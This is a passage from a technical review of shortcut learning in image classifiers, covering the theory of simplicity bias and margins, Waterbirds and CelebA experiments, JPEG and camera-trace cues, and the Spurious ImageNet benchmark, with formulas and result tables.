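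They also tested the penalty on coloured digits, where it raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% on images with the link between colour and label reversed. This case is less clean because the researchers had deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. Colour therefore predicted the training labels better than the digit's shape did, and a perfect learner would have used it too. The penalised network still answered by colour when shown colour without a digit, but when a digit was present, its shape usually outweighed the colour. On this view, the main problem is that a network that learns the cue fails to learn anything else.

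### The part played by the loss

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, objected that simplicity bias explains only the early part of training. Simplicity bias compares simple features with complex ones, but a model can also choose wrongly between two equally simple features. They showed this with a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs. One input was the label itself, a perfect core feature. Another was a cue that agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times larger, and the remaining 298 inputs were noise. The model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, but its accuracy on new examples fell below 40% when the researchers reversed the cue.

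Many sets of weights fit the training examples perfectly. Gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the direction of the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. The cue needs a weight of only 0.1 to produce that margin, while the core feature needs a weight of 1. In some examples the cue disagrees with the label, but the model can memorise those from their noise.

Their theorem gives conditions under which the model must rely more on the cue than on the core feature. With $n$ training examples, $k$ exceptions, $d$ inputs and a cue $B$ times the size of the core feature, it holds with high probability for large enough $n$ if

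$$k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1\, k \log(3n), \qquad B > C_2 \sqrt{d/k},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. In words, the exceptions must be few, there must be enough noise to memorise them, and the cue must be strong. The model does not need more parameters than examples, so avoiding very large models is no guarantee against shortcuts.

The theorem covers only linear models with two classes, but some of its practical implications held in deep networks. Losses that push all margins towards the same value raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds on land or water backgrounds, from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. After choosing their training settings by worst-group accuracy, Puli and colleagues reached 72.8% on the worst group of CelebA with ordinary cross-entropy, compared with 40.4% in *Gradient Starvation*. Some settings did more than 20 points worse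 than others, so a difference in settings could easily look like an effect of size when a small model is compared with a large one.

### A proof that a network learns the shortcut first

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) goes beyond linear models to analyse a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of examples. Every example is a list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ if the first two numbers differ and $-1$ if they are the same, a rule called XOR ("exclusive or"). Neither number alone gives any information about the label, so the network has to learn the combination, which serves as the core feature. The third number is the cue, and it matches the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of examples. The remaining numbers are random.

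The theorem concerns very rare exceptions, with $\lambda$ shrinking faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows. It looks at the network after enough training to learn XOR if there were no cue. With high probability,

$$\text{accuracy where the cue agrees} \ge 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{accuracy where it disagrees} \le d^{-C},$$

for a constant $C$. For large $d$ the network is thus right on nearly every ordinary example and wrong on nearly every exception.

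The proof follows the weights through training. In a very short first phase, the weights on the cue line up with the signs of the second layer's weights. The cue weights then grow exponentially, because the cue predicts the label by itself. The weights on the XOR combination also grow, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. In the last and longest phase, the margins on ordinary examples are large, so those examples have little effect on the weights. The cue weights grow more slowly and the XOR weights almost stop growing, much as in gradient starvation.

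What happens if the share of exceptions stays constant? LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and an idealised calculation for this case, but no full proof. The exceptions eventually push back, and the cue stops growing when its margin reaches $\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. In the idealised version, which follows a single unit, the core feature then grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\gamma^*.$$

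This rate is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and about 0.014 when 0.1% are, so the core feature takes roughly 30 times as long to overtake the cue in the second case. In simulations with a large enough share of exceptions, several units began to learn XOR at around step 500. The network ended up with one group of units for XOR and another for the cue, and it classified the exceptions correctly.

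An ImageNet network differs greatly from this model. It has dozens of layers and a thousand classes, its inputs are photographs rather than lists of independent binary numbers, and it can draw on many cues and core features at once. The proof also assumes fresh examples at every step, while ImageNet training usually reuses the same images many times. Unlike a watermark, the model's cue has a value in every example and almost always predicts the label. In the carton example, a third of the marked images show something else. The theorem therefore applies better to backgrounds shared by nearly every image of a class than to watermarks.

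### Reasons to expect improvement

A larger dataset contains more exceptions, even if their share stays the same. The 100 marked non-cartons in a million images become 100,000 in a billion. A model of fixed size may no longer be able to memorise them. In the theorem of Puli and colleagues, $k$ grows with the dataset while $d$ stays fixed, so the condition $d \ge C_1 k \log(3n)$ eventually fails.

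Without the noise, the model has to fit ordinary examples and exceptions with just two weights, $w_{\text{core}}$ and $w_{\text{cue}}$:

$$w_{\text{core}} + B\,w_{\text{cue}} \ge 1, \qquad w_{\text{core}} - B\,w_{\text{cue}} \ge 1.$$

The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are $w_{\text{core}} = 1$ and $w_{\text{cue}} = 0$, so a model with these weights does not use the cue. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) pointed this out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* and showed that gradient descent approaches this solution very slowly. After training for a time $t$, the cue's influence relative to the core feature's shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$, so going from a thousand steps to a million would only halve it.

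Finer classes can also help. If feeders appear in 30% of hummingbird images and in 0.01% of the images in 999 other classes, a feeder alone makes "hummingbird" 75% likely. Adding a "bird feeder" class of the same size, with a feeder in every image, lowers this to about 21%. Adding classes works for objects that someone would think to name, so it does little about watermarks or picture borders. Finer classes may also make the problem worse, because telling two similar warblers apart requires subtle features of plumage, while a difference in their habitats remains as easy to see as before.

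Finally, larger networks can represent more complicated features. In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) studied a network whose first layer is random and fixed, fitted to data with a majority and a minority group. They found that increasing the network's size beyond the point where it fits the training data always improves predictions for the minority, though in plain linear regression a larger model could make them worse. This result is encouraging about rare cases in general, but it is less informative about watermarks because the two groups have the same inputs and differ only in the rule that links inputs to outputs, so no visible cue separates them.

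A network may also fail to learn a harder feature even when it is capable of learning it. The networks in the stacked-picture experiment were large enough to recognise cars and trucks, but they did not do so when the pictures also contained a digit.

### Reasons to expect shortcuts to persist

Larger datasets still contain spurious correlations, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* singles out large, automatically scraped web datasets as prone to accidental ones. Near-duplicate images can strengthen such a correlation without adding information. Nagarajan and colleagues started with a dataset in which a planted cue was unrelated to the label, then duplicated the images where cue and label agreed until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the cue, although the dataset contained no new images.

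Developers also have little reason to remove a cue if they judge a model by held-out accuracy, the score they usually report, because some reliance on the cue can improve that score. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a regression model's reliance on a spurious feature and its error on data like the training data.

The main theoretical argument against larger models is that spare capacity lets them memorise exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, compared the cost of two ways to fit every training example, where cost means the total size of the squared weights. In their linear model the cue is precise and the core feature is noisy. A model that uses the cue has to memorise only the $n_{\min}$ exceptions. A model that uses the core feature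 has to memorise a fixed fraction of all $n$ examples, because noise makes the core feature misleading that often. With constants $a$, $b$ and $c$,

$$\text{cost using the cue} \le a + b\,n_{\min}, \qquad \text{cost using the core feature} \ge c\,n.$$

When exceptions to a cue are rare enough, a model that relies on the cue has to memorise fewer training examples than one that relies on the object itself. One theorem covers the case where at most about one example in 2,000 is an exception. It shows that a large enough model then misclassifies at least two thirds of the examples in its worst group, while a model with no capacity to memorise can keep that error below a quarter.

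The comparison with the small model assumes training that gives rare groups extra weight. Without it, the networks of Sagawa and colleagues did badly on rare groups at every size, so there was little room for larger models to do worse. Whether theory predicts harm or benefit from size also depends on the data, partly on the share of exceptions. In simulations with 3,000 examples, larger models did worse on exceptions when these made up 10% of the data and the cue was much less noisy than the core feature. When exceptions made up half the data, larger models did better than all the smaller ones.

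### Predictions that experiments can test

Researchers can add a spurious cue to training images, choose how often it fails to match the label, and then vary model size and dataset size separately. The theories predict different results for each kind of change.

| What grows | What stays fixed | Predicted reliance on the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Training images | Rises if exceptions are rare and the core feature is noisy; falls if cue and class are nearly unrelated |
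| Amount of data | Model size and sources of images | Changes little while the model can memorise the exceptions, then falls |
| Variety of data | Model size and number of images | Falls for cues that come from particular sources; changes little for cues that accompany the object everywhere, unless new images or classes separate the two |

The theory also predicts that reliance on the cue should hardly change when model size and the amount of data grow together, as they usually do, provided the model grows enough to keep memorising. In Sagawa and colleagues' comparison of how much a model must memorise, multiplying the data by ten multiplies both $n_{\min}$ and $n$ by ten, so using the cue still requires less memorisation. If reliance clearly dropped under those conditions, with the cue's share held constant, that would be evidence that large networks learn core features for reasons this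 theory leaves out.

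## Training experiments with planted correlations

To test such predictions, researchers plant a cue in the training images, train a network, and test it on images where the cue no longer matches the class. If two training runs differ only in how often the cue matched the class, that difference caused any gap in the results. Audits of finished models cannot establish the cause, because nobody knows how the same model would have behaved after training on other data. But because the researchers choose the cue and its strength, the results are poor evidence of how common shortcuts are in ordinary image collections.

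### Larger classifiers on Waterbirds

The best-known test of this kind is Waterbirds. Its designers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water, usually putting waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Researchers report worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background. A model that judged by the background alone would score close to zero.

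In 2020 Sagawa and colleagues used Waterbirds to test whether larger models rely more on the background. They ran every picture through the same pretrained ResNet-18, computed up to 10,000 random combinations of its outputs, and trained a simple classifier on those combinations. They made the model larger by using more combinations, without changing the ResNet-18. They gave each of the four bird-and-background groups the same total weight in training, so one waterbird on land counted far more than one landbird on land.

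The classifier with the lowest worst-group error used only 90 combinations, too few to fit all the training images, and misclassified 26.6% of its worst group. Classifiers that did fit them all had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%, although their average error was lower. The CelebA hair-colour task showed the same pattern. The narrowest version of a ResNet-10 misclassified 25.6% of its worst group, while versions wide enough to fit every training image misclassified more than 60%.

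The weighting accounts for much of this difference. A small classifier cannot fit every image, so it favours those with the most weight. A large one can fit them all by memorising the rare ones. In the linear case that Sagawa and colleagues analysed, such a classifier ends up the same with or without the weights. When they trained classifiers without weights, worst-group error was about 44% on Waterbirds and above 50% on CelebA at every size.

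Discarding images worked better than weighting them. The researchers kept 56 images from each Waterbirds group, less than 5% of the dataset in total, and 3.4% of CelebA. When the groups were equal in size, larger models had lower error both on average and on the worst group. A large CelebA network trained on the reduced set misclassified 15.1% of its worst group, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the images. Extra capacity was harmful only when exceptions to the cue were rare, which agrees with the theory.

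### Pretraining on more data

Most developers do not weight groups, because they don't know in advance which cues to look for. Pham, Chan and colleagues therefore used ordinary training and made whole networks deeper or wider (*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, 2021). Networks trained from scratch did about equally badly at every size. Pretrained networks improved on Waterbirds as they grew, and a ResNet-152's worst-group error was about 18% lower than a ResNet-18's. On CelebA, size made almost no difference even with pretraining.

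In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) also varied the pretraining data. They took transformers and convolutional networks pretrained on either ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k, fine-tuned them on Waterbirds, and measured worst-group accuracy.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | After ImageNet-1k | After ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, tiny | 5.6 | 41.8% | 71.7% |
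| Transformer, small | 21.8 | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| Transformer, base | 86.1 | 44.6% | 89.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| ResNet-50, three times as wide | 211 | 60.3% | 80.5% |

Every network did better after pretraining on the larger dataset, but larger models did consistently better only with that pretraining. After pretraining on ImageNet-1k, the widest convolutional network had the lowest score of the three. Model size and pretraining data therefore seem to interact, and a study that varied only one of them could easily find no effect.

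The transformer rows exaggerate the effect of the data because the versions pretrained on ImageNet-1k also had different augmentation (random changes made to images during training). The comparison is cleaner for the convolutional networks, which gained about 12 to 20 points. But ImageNet-21k has both more images and more classes, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its variety.

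Ghosal and colleagues also pasted each of 11,788 birds onto both kinds of background. The largest transformer gave the same answer on both backgrounds for 93.9% of the birds when pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and for 71.9% when pretrained on ImageNet-1k.

These findings are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, because the studies enlarged different parts of the model. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues kept the image features fixed and increased only the capacity to memorise. Pham and colleagues and Ghosal and colleagues changed the network that produces the features. A better-pretrained network probably separates ducks from sparrows more cleanly even before it is trained on Waterbirds. The bird would then be a less noisy core feature, in the memorisation theory's terms, and a model that uses it would have fewer images left to memorise.

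The training procedure matters too. Like the best classifier of Sagawa and colleagues, the tiny transformer was too small to fit all the Waterbirds training images. But without extra weight for the rare groups, it had the lowest score in the ImageNet-21k column.

In all these studies, the background cue came from a fine-tuning set of fewer than 5,000 images. The results show that large pretrained networks can avoid relying on a cue in a small fine-tuning set. They don't show whether networks learn shortcuts from the large pretraining sets themselves.

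### Which layers produce the shortcut

A network that takes a shortcut may have failed to learn what the object looks like, or it may have learned this without using it. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, separated these possibilities by training some layers of a network on biased images and the rest on clean ones. The shortcut cues were a handwritten digit blended into the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures, the background in Waterbirds, and the person's sex in the CelebA hair task. The cue matched the class in 127 of every 128 images in the more strongly biased set, and carried no information about the class in the clean images.

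Both early and later layers contributed to the shortcut, early layers mostly by picking up the cue and later layers mostly by losing features of the object. The last layer contributed most to that loss. In networks fine-tuned from ImageNet, training only the last layer on clean images removed two thirds to nine tenths of the extra errors that the stronger bias caused. The earlier layers must therefore still have encoded most of what the network needed to recognise the object.

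*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) supports this with a comparison of many architectures and pretraining methods, both as trained and after retraining only the last layer. Models with higher ordinary accuracy generally had better core features and better worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, however, many models had worst-group accuracy near 20% before the retraining, regardless of their average accuracy. Transformers and convolutional networks did not differ qualitatively in this comparison, so the advantage of transformers in the results of Ghosal and colleagues may not be general.

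The experiments of Tsoy and Konstantinov also show what pretraining does for one architecture. Their ResNet-18 had these error rates on clean test images after training on the strongly biased sets:

| Planted cue | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Digit in the corner | 48.4% | 25.3% |
| Background | 36.7% | 18.2% |
| Person's sex | 21.4% | 19.4% |

Without the planted cue, the error rates were between 2% and 7%. Pretraining roughly halved the errors for the digit and the background but hardly helped with hair colour, where Pham and colleagues had also found no benefit from size. This may be because ImageNet's classes are mostly animals and objects, so a network gets little training in classifying hair independently of the rest of a person. If so, the benefit of pretraining on a large collection depends on how closely its classes resemble those in the later task.

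Architecture affected error rates for only some cues. Among the four pretrained networks, error rates with the digit ranged from 11.6% for ConvNeXt-T, a modernised convolutional network, to 52.4% for the older VGG-11, but with hair colour all four were close to 20%. More exceptions also reduced errors. ResNet-18's error rate with the digit fell from 25.3% to 11.5% when the researchers forced a match in only 15 of every 16 images. All four networks are small, so these experiments do not test the effect of model size.

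### Traces of cameras and compression

To find out whether networks learn shortcuts from a large image collection, researchers need a cue that they can measure and change in every image. One such cue is the faint traces that cameras and image-saving software leave in a photograph. JPEG compression, for example, discards some fine detail and colour information, with little visible effect at high quality settings. A network that uses such a trace to identify the object is using a spurious feature.

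*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 pretrained networks for traces of how an image was processed or captured. A simple classifier was trained to predict which of six JPEG settings an image had, using only a network's output. With some networks it was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The most sensitive networks had been trained to match images with captions, followed by some trained on class labels, mainly ConvNeXt models.

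Model size does not explain the differences. The researchers took photographs from phones and conventional cameras and checked how many of each photograph's ten most similar images came from the same type of device. The share was 57.1% for a ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters and 53.1% for a transformer with 632 million, both trained on ImageNet-21k labels.

Ramos and colleagues also measured how much compression affects classification. They classified each test image by the labels of the most similar training images, using two setups. In the first, training images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image, and all others had a different compression. In the second, training images of the correct class had a different compression, and all others had the same compression as the test image. If compression did not matter, accuracy would be the same in both setups, so the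 gap measures how much the network relies on compression instead of the object.

The camera experiment used 730 objects and scenes, each photographed once with a phone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the network had to find the other photograph of the same subject among pictures of other things. One network that was almost always right fell below 85% accuracy when the wrong pictures came from the same type of camera as the given photograph.

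### How strongly compression goes with class

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, proposed that networks pick up these traces because the traces help them predict labels. Pictures in one class often have similar origins, and therefore similar settings. To measure the link they used Cramér's V, which compares the number of images $O_{ij}$ in class $i$ with setting $j$ to the number $E_{ij}$ expected if class and setting were unrelated. With $n$ images, $r$ classes and $c$ settings,

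$$V = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n\,\min(r-1,\,c-1)} \sum_{i,j} \frac{(O_{ij}-E_{ij})^2}{E_{ij}}}.$$

The value is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if every class has a single setting (given fewer settings than classes). For JPEG settings it was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k.

Both values are small and partly due to chance. With many classes, random variation alone produces a $V$ of about $\sqrt{r/n}$ by this formula, or roughly 0.03 for ImageNet-1k and 0.04 for ImageNet-21k. Subtracting the squares of these chance values from the squares of the measured ones and taking the root leaves about 0.04 and 0.055. The link is still stronger in ImageNet-21k, but only slightly.

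Stojnić and colleagues compared networks pretrained on the two collections, using four architectures. The ImageNet-21k networks consistently encoded more information about compression and cameras, and these traces interfered more with their performance. More labelled data went with greater reliance on spurious cues, the opposite of the Waterbirds result. The two findings concern different cues, so a network can become better at separating birds from backgrounds while becoming more sensitive to compression.

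It is less clear that the stronger correlation is the reason. The collections also differ in number of classes, number of images and content. The training recipes differed too, though Stojnić and colleagues describe those differences as minor. Learning to tell 21,000 classes apart might make a model more sensitive to fine detail of every kind, including compression traces that have no link to the class. Testing four architectures does not remove this doubt, because all four comparisons use the same two collections.

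### Planting compression in ImageNet

A controlled experiment avoids most of these problems. Stojnić and colleagues combined 11 levels of JPEG quality with two ways of storing colour to get 22 settings, and assigned one at random to each ImageNet-1k class. They recompressed each training image with its class's setting with probability $p$, and otherwise with a random one, so Cramér's V between class and setting is roughly $p$. They trained a new ResNet-50 for each value of $p$ from 0 to 100%, keeping the photographs, classes, architecture and training recipe the same.

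This cue cannot identify a class by itself, because 1,000 classes share 22 settings, or about 45 classes per setting. Even at $p = 100\%$, the network needs other cues to distinguish classes that share a setting.

As $p$ rose, the networks encoded more information about compression, and this information interfered more with classification. Accuracy on the original test images did not drop noticeably at low values of $p$ but fell clearly at high ones. Accuracy rose on test images with the same planted link, so an ordinary held-out test would have given higher scores to networks that used the shortcut, even as they got worse at recognising untouched photographs. In a plot of the network's internal features for two of the classes at $p = 100\%$, the images grouped by compression setting, and the classes were almost completely mixed.

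Networks trained with the compression link also became more sensitive to resizing and to the camera's make and aperture, although nobody had planted those cues. They had apparently learned to use fine pixel detail in general. In an ordinary ResNet-50, information about compression grew through the early layers and then declined in the deeper ones. With a strong planted link, it kept growing in the deeper layers, which no longer filtered it out.

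The researchers repeated the experiment with resizing instead of compression, and with two transformers of about 22 and 86 million parameters. Sensitivity rose with the strength of the planted link each time. This is evidence that the effect is not limited to one network, but it does not show whether size matters, because they did not compare how susceptible the two transformers were. In another variant, they linked only some of the classes to a setting, but linked those completely. This seemed to affect the networks more than a weaker link across all classes. A low average such as 0.047 could therefore hide a few strongly linked classes, for example those whose images came mainly from one website.

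The natural link in ImageNet-1k is about as strong as a planted link with a $p$ of 5%, which is in the range where accuracy did not noticeably suffer. For a ResNet-50 trained on the original images, reversing the compression arrangement changed accuracy by only 2.7 points, even though that test is deliberately extreme. The network trained with $p = 0$ was less sensitive than the one trained on the original images, which suggests that the natural link has some effect. But recompressing every image at random is also a form of augmentation, and may have taught the network to ignore compression.

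### Captions in place of class labels

Stojnić and colleagues ran a similar test with captions, using about 40 million web images that still had their camera data attached. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Camera settings varied by topic; football pictures, for example, tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They then drew three sets of 6.4 million images each, varying how strongly topic and camera settings were associated, and trained a ResNet-50 on each set to match images with captions.

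Cramér's V was 0.166 in the set with the weakest correlation, 0.255 in the set drawn at random and 0.396 in the set with the strongest correlation. The network trained on the strongest correlation was the most affected by compression, resizing and camera type, and the worst at recognising objects. The network trained on the weakest was the best at recognising objects and tended to be the least affected. All three sets have the same number of images, so the amount of data cannot explain the differences.

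This experiment is less tightly controlled than the one on ImageNet, because the researchers changed the association by selecting different photographs, and the sets could differ in other ways. However, common topics in one set were generally common in the others. One advantage is that the correlations came from real photographs, with no artificial recompression. The random set also had a much higher $V$ than ImageNet's classes. The two values are not directly comparable, since one concerns combinations of camera settings and the other compression, but weak associations in ImageNet do not guarantee weak associations in web collections.

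### Reducing the sensitivity

Ramos and colleagues suspected that strong augmentation protects networks against these traces. Stojnić and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 on the original ImageNet-1k with random colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey. They also tried adding a single layer after training that adjusts the network's output until a second classifier can no longer distinguish the JPEG settings. The distraction columns show the change in score, in percentage points, between the two opposite arrangements of the cue.

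| ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k | Accuracy | JPEG distraction | Resizing distraction | Camera distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Added augmentation | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Correction after training | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Each method removed much of the sensitivity and lowered accuracy by about one point. The correction used only JPEG settings but also reduced the effect of resizing and cameras, which fits the finding that the planted link had spread to them. Neither method required a smaller network or fewer images, so training on a large collection does not make the sensitivity unavoidable.

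The added augmentation also raised accuracy on drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects from 34.5% to 37.7%, and on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. Some of that gain may have nothing to do with compression, since training on blurred and grey images can also help a network recognise sketches. The correction after training is a more specific test, because it leaves the original network unchanged and targets JPEG settings. It improved accuracy on shifted images in many of the networks that Stojnić and colleagues tried, with the largest gains in those most sensitive to compression, but sometimes lowered it in less sensitive ones.

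## Test images that show the cue without the object

A photograph of a feeder with no bird on it directly tests whether feeders mislead a classifier. The test requires only a suitable photograph, with no heatmap or planted correlation. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) collected 7,500 photographs that show a cue without its object, covering 100 ImageNet classes. They used the same images and scoring to test dozens of classifiers of very different sizes, from a ResNet-50 to networks with about a billion parameters.

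They distinguish two ways a cue can do harm. In a *class extension*, the model applies a class to pictures that show only the cue, such as "freight car" to a wall covered in graffiti. The ImageNet test set has few such walls, so people discover the problem only after they deploy the model. In the second case, two classes share the cue. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the model labels many fountains "fireboat". The hummingbird feeder causes both kinds of error. Classifiers label empty feeders "hummingbird", and some also give that label to a bee on a feeder, although "bee" is one of the thousand classes.

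### Splitting a class score into directions

Neuhaus and colleagues developed class-wise neural PCA to find candidate cues. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of data points varies most. Here each point is a training image of one class, described by what the network's last hidden layer contributes to that class's score.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of numbers that this layer produces for image $x$, and $w_k$ the weights that class $k$ gives them. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives

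$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x),$$

whose entries add up to the score for class $k$, apart from a constant. The method subtracts the class average $\bar\psi_k$ and computes the main directions of variation $v_1, v_2, \dots$ among the training images of the class. Write $d(x)$ for the difference between an image's list and the class average, and $s_l$ for the sum of the entries of $v_l$. Direction $l$ then contributes

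$$\alpha_l(x) = s_l\; v_l^{\top} d(x)$$

to the score, and the full class score $f_k(x)$ is a constant plus the sum of these contributions. An $\alpha$ of 5 means that the image scores 5 points more for this class than it would if it were average in that direction. Since classifiers turn scores into probabilities with an exponential, 5 points multiply the odds of the class against any other by about 150.

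For "hummingbird", the second direction corresponded to the feeder, which is fully visible in 15% of the training images and partly visible in another 15%. Five random hummingbird photographs had feeder contributions between about −1 and 2. Ten photographs of feeders without a hummingbird had contributions between about 3 and 6, and the network assigned each at least a 78% probability of being a hummingbird.

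*DiG-IN* (2023), from the same research group, checks whether such directions drive predictions. It starts from a generated picture of, say, a great white shark and alters it to raise or lower only the contribution of the cue, here water and foam. The shark hardly changes, but the network's confidence in "great white shark" changes considerably.

### Thirteen hours of labelling

The search used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose last hidden layer has 2,048 units and therefore gives 2,048 directions per class. The researchers took the 128 with the most variation. For each one, they started from a plain grey image and changed it slightly to raise that direction's contribution as far as possible. This produces recognisable shapes in an adversarially trained network, but meaningless noise in an ordinary one. They kept the ten directions per class whose pictures the network most confidently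 assigned to the class. If a picture shows a feeder and no bird, and the network still classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder is probably a harmful cue.

A machine learning researcher then looked at each of the ten directions. A direction counted as spurious if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training images with the highest contribution all showed the same thing, and heatmaps for those images mostly highlighted areas outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet-1k, and produced 337 candidates. A second person checked them and rejected 15, leaving 322 harmful spurious features in 230 of the 1,000 classes.

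The share of ImageNet classes with a harmful shortcut may be higher than 23%. The labellers saw ten directions per class, from a single network with only 57.4% accuracy on ImageNet, and could recognise only cues that look like something separate from the object. They would also miss a cue that appears in every training image of a class, because it is part of the class average and is therefore absorbed into the constant.

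However, the labellers judged each feature from a generated picture and some training images, so a feature could be counted before anyone had seen it mislead a network on a real photograph. Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed 100 of the features using real photographs that misled a network. The safest conclusion is therefore that at least 10% of the classes have a harmful spurious feature in ordinary networks trained on ImageNet-1k.

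The spurious features found also depend heavily on the method. Salient ImageNet's method, which accepts any spurious feature, harmful or not, found 630 in 357 classes when applied to all of ImageNet. But it found none in 46 of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues later tested, including "hummingbird" and "koala", so each method misses cues that the other finds. Neither count measures how many predictions go wrong in practice, which depends, for example, on how often people photograph feeders without hummingbirds.

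### Spurious ImageNet and its score

The test set, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 features, one feature per class. Nearly all come from OpenImages, a public collection of about 9 million photographs. The researchers ranked these by the contribution of the cue and reviewed them in that order. They kept a photograph if two people agreed that it showed the cue and not the object, and at least two of four chosen classifiers had named the absent object. Many of the "hummingbird" pictures show red flowers instead of feeders, because OpenImages has few pictures of hummingbird feeders and the feeders have parts that imitate flowers.

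The score compares these photographs with ordinary ImageNet test images of the class. If $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are test images of hummingbirds, $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are pictures of the cue alone, and $p$ is the model's probability for "hummingbird", the score is the share of pairs in which the real hummingbird gets the higher probability:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,p(x_i) > p(s_j)\,\big].$$

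Suppose a model gives two hummingbird images scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two images of empty feeders scores of 0.7 and 0.1. The hummingbird image has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC (area under the curve) is 0.75. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The mean AUC is the average over the 100 classes.

A model can have a high AUC and still give many wrong answers. If the feeders in the example scored 0.55 and 0.52, the AUC would be 1, even though the model would call both hummingbirds. In practice, a large ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21k had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", where the cue is handwriting, but still labelled more than 70% of the handwriting pictures "quill".

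A classifier with 1,000 classes has to divide its probability among them even when none fits, so some of these wrong answers may occur because "hummingbird" is the least bad label for a bush of red flowers. That would be a weaker explanation for an AUC below 1, which requires the model to be more confident that some flower images show hummingbirds than that some real hummingbird images do.

### More data and larger models

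Several networks in the comparison exist in versions that differ mainly in their training data. The table gives the mean AUC for each version.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 0.802 | 0.892 | 0.939 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 54 | 0.846 | 0.892 | 0.919 |
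| EfficientNetV2-L | 119 | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| DeiT3-S | 22 | 0.851 | 0.845 | – |
| DeiT3-L | 304 | 0.863 | 0.895 | – |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised the score of every network here except the smallest. ConvNeXt-L's distance from a perfect score fell by more than half, from 0.197 to 0.090.

Model size made much less difference. ConvNeXt-L has more than twice the parameters of ConvNeXt-B but scored almost the same when both had only ImageNet-1k. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, the larger ConvNeXt and the larger DeiT3 scored higher than their smaller versions, but the two EfficientNets did not show this pattern. The ConvNeXt and DeiT3 results resemble what Ghosal and colleagues found on Waterbirds. EVA-G, a transformer with about a billion parameters, scored 0.919, only 0.002 more than a ViT-B less than a tenth of its size.

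Training on many more images did not reliably help either. A ResNet-50 whose training drew on a billion Instagram pictures scored 0.850, against 0.851 for one trained on ImageNet-1k alone, and the two were equally accurate on ImageNet. A ResNeXt-50 did improve with the Instagram pictures, from 0.783 to 0.857. A ConvNeXt-L pretrained on about two billion captioned web images was more accurate on ImageNet than the one pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but scored lower on Spurious ImageNet (0.879 against 0.910). The training recipes differ in all these comparisons, and they evidently affect the score, since a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet-1k scored only 0.748.

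Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-21k has an advantage because of its classes, which include "flag", "bird feeder" and "eucalyptus". Theory predicts this benefit from finer classes, and it depends more on the variety of the data than on the amount.

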